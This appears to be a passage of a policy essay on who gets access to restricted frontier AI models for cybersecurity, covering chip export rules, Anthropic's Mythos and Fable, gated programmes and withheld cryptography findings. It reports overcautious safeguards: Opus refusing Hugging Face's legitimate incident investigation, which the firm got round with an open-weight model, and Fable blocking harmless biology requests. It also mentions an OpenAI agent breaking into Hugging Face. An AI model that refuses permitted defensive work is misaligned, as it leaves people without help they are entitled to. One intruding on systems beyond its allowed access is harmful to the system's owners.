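Another American rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese firms had been renting access abroad to chips they couldn't import. The rule limits how much computing they can use for any purpose, so it could slow a company that reads medical scans as well as one that builds weapons. Its defenders can answer that a government can't ration only the computing used for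 weapons.

### How a head start can protect everyone

Suppose an AI model can find a serious flaw in software that hospitals use. Defenders need 60 days to find the flaw, repair it and get every hospital to install the repair. Attackers need 10 days to turn the flaw into a working attack. If both groups get the model on the same day, hospitals are exposed for 50 days. If defenders get it 50 days earlier, the repair is in place by the time the attackers are ready.

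People with the least access to AI gain as much as anyone from restrictions on dangerous systems. A tenant who loses her savings to a hacker may miss the rent, whereas a landlord with fifty flats probably has insurance. The tenant has no use for a tool for hacking hospitals, so she loses almost nothing if it is kept from her.

There is some evidence that giving defenders early access to the strongest systems helps them find flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares firms in Project Glasswing with Chinese firms, which had no access. Within six months the Glasswing firms had more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and the increase was largest for the most serious flaws. Researchers who would otherwise have looked for those flaws moved on to other software, so some of the benefit reached people outside the programme. The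 number of disclosures does not show how many attacks were prevented, though, and each disclosure also tells attackers where to look.

The example also shows that a restriction helps only for a limited time. If attackers get an equally good model from somewhere else 20 days after the defenders get theirs, hospitals are exposed for 30 days, however long the first developer keeps its model back. Attackers may already have such an alternative. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Once every hospital has installed the repair, keeping the model back no longer protects them from that flaw. New software brings new flaws, so a developer may have reason to continue the restriction, but it should have to demonstrate that reason.

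### Why the excluded may distrust the gatekeeper

A developer that decides who may use its strongest model often competes with the people it turns away. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the company's own security product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2. A rival security firm can apply to use Mythos in its work for clients, but it can't yet sell a product that lets customers query the model themselves. Anthropic has a good safety reason for this restriction, since it would not have vetted those customers. The restriction also protects Anthropic's product from competition, and a rival can't tell how much each reason counted.

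Approved customers gain an advantage as well. If two firms bid to test a bank's defences and only one has Mythos, the bank will probably choose that one. The winner can then cite that contract when it bids for the next one.

Safety restrictions exclude some people who defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in by an OpenAI agent when its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused to help because of its cybersecurity safeguards. The company switched to an open-weight model, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues more generally that a fully closed model reduces misuse but leaves defence dependent on one vendor's private decisions about whom to help. As a compromise, it favours OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks people's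 identities and has admitted thousands of individual defenders.

Reasons for restricting access are hardest to check when nobody publishes them. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't even be sure who decides. Quartz, citing CNBC, described a new programme that would require companies to get government approval before bringing partners into a launch. A White House official replied that the government approves nothing and that decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

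Outsiders know even less about models that never leave the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that the public should care about these models even if every released model is safe, because companies use them to build later ones. Customers can't complain about them as they could about a product, because they never see them. Early use could also give a company a permanent lead over its rivals, if AI speeds up AI research enough.

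### What each view would accept

On Nozick's view, a developer may refuse to sell, but a government that forbids a sale to a willing buyer needs a justification, which can be preventing harm to others. Nozick allowed people to prohibit risky activities, but he thought they should compensate anyone whom the ban put at a real disadvantage, for example a person with epilepsy who may not drive and so has to pay for taxis. A security researcher whom the state shuts out of Mythos could claim compensation on similar grounds. People who defend unequal access because prices will fall would add that the restriction must be temporary, since their argument depends on others getting the technology later.

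Supporters of a guaranteed minimum would ask whether the version left for everyone else is good enough. People can live decent lives without AI help with hacking, but patients need clear answers about their illnesses, so a safeguard that blocks a patient's question because it resembles a terrorist's does harm. This view also gives a reason for restrictions, because a minimum that includes health care is worth little if cyberattacks keep closing hospitals.

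Those who would limit the gap can answer the levelling-down objection more easily than usual here, because withholding the capability makes other people safer. But they would object to the side effects. Like the weaker competitor in the prize example, a security firm without Mythos may lose contracts, and it would bear that loss for everyone's safety while its approved rival gains.

Relational egalitarians would care most about who holds the power to restrict access. A well-meaning gatekeeper still dominates people if it can cut them off without having to answer to anyone. For Lazar, a good aim alone would not justify that power.

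Together these views suggest five conditions for a justified restriction.

| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Who has most reason to insist on it |
|---|---|---|
| It covers only the dangerous capability | People lose harmless help | Supporters of a minimum |
| The criteria are public | Access goes to friends and large customers | Relational egalitarians |
| Somebody reviews it regularly, and it ends when the danger does | A safety measure becomes a permanent privilege | People who rely on falling prices |
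| The excluded share in the protection | Some people bear the cost of others' safety | Nozick, and holders of the priority view |
| No interested party decides alone | Safety becomes an excuse for beating rivals | Relational egalitarians and supporters of limits |

These conditions require more of the gatekeeper than some proposals for controlled access do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would allocate the most capable systems by legitimate need, responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse. It would log every use so that each could be traced to an accountable party. Logging makes users answerable to the gatekeeper, but the gatekeeper also has to be answerable to the people it refuses.

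Openness about how a developer screens applicants for its strongest systems can conflict with safety. An attacker who knows exactly what evidence an applicant needs can try to forge it, so the developer may reasonably keep some of its checks secret. It has less reason to hide the general standard or how many people it turns away.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses don't affect the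 newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

The companies say they look for weaknesses because cryptographers come to trust a system only after many people have tried to break it, and because early warning gives defenders time. They also point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. If somebody else could find the same weaknesses next year, publishing the method now would mainly help people who couldn't have found it themselves.

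Withholding knowledge of how to break encryption is the easiest kind of withholding to defend, because hardly anyone loses a useful service without it. The companies also don't keep all such work secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks that affected no systems in use. The companies' new safeguards against helping people develop attacks could hinder honest cryptographers, so those safeguards need watching.

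People without access are protected too, because the replacement standards are already public and nobody needs a frontier model to adopt them. But banks and government offices have to make the change, and people with old phones may wait longest. The companies have a small advantage because they know which methods are weak and can replace those first, while everyone else has to treat a wide range of systems as suspect. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

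Outsiders can check very little, however. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared, so anyone who had known beforehand could have profited from both. That is a good reason to record who learned what and when.

Two competing companies and a government took part in the decision, so it wasn't left to a single interested party. But the National Security Agency, which publicly urged faster upgrades on 2 December, also breaks foreign codes, so other countries may doubt that it wants every weakness repaired. Briefing several governments would help. The companies have given no date for publishing their methods, but they could commit to a review every six months of whether to publish, until the most important systems have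 been upgraded. Some secrecy may have to last longer, since a spy who recorded encrypted messages this year could read them if the method were published in 2030.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic keeps Mythos from most people because the model could help somebody carry out large cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons. It built Fable to release nearly everything else. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that in June the company tuned Fable's safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, knowing that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most users therefore got a frontier model sooner than if Anthropic had waited for perfect safeguards.

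People who work in biology would have met those false alarms far more often than people who write advertisements. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The correction suggests that the original restriction was much too broad and that Anthropic was willing to review it.

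The criteria for security work are public and detailed. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual researcher with a paid plan can apply for defensive access with a government photo ID and a description of the work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Firms that carry out test attacks need more proof. A small firm without a recognised accreditation must have two certified testers and have been registered for at least a year, so it can't qualify in its first year. For the most sensitive work, such as testing power grids, Anthropic reviews applications with the US government and sets no target date. Meeting the published criteria doesn't guarantee approval at the higher levels.

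Access has widened quickly. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations and later added about 150 in more than fifteen countries, before applications opened to individuals. Anthropic has still not stated a condition for ending the restriction. It could, for instance, commit to releasing an ability to everyone once freely available models have it, since withholding it would then stop few attackers.

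Anthropic allowed some of the protection to be shared only after outside pressure. Its agreements with the first partners kept their findings confidential, which it says the partners had asked for. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company let partners share their findings with other organisations after Josh Gottheimer, a US congressman, asked it to reconsider those terms.

Anthropic fails the last condition for most applications, because it decides them itself while selling its own security product. It can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and the only remedy it lists for a refused applicant is to reapply after seven days. An independent appeals body would answer much of this objection without making Mythos easier to misuse.
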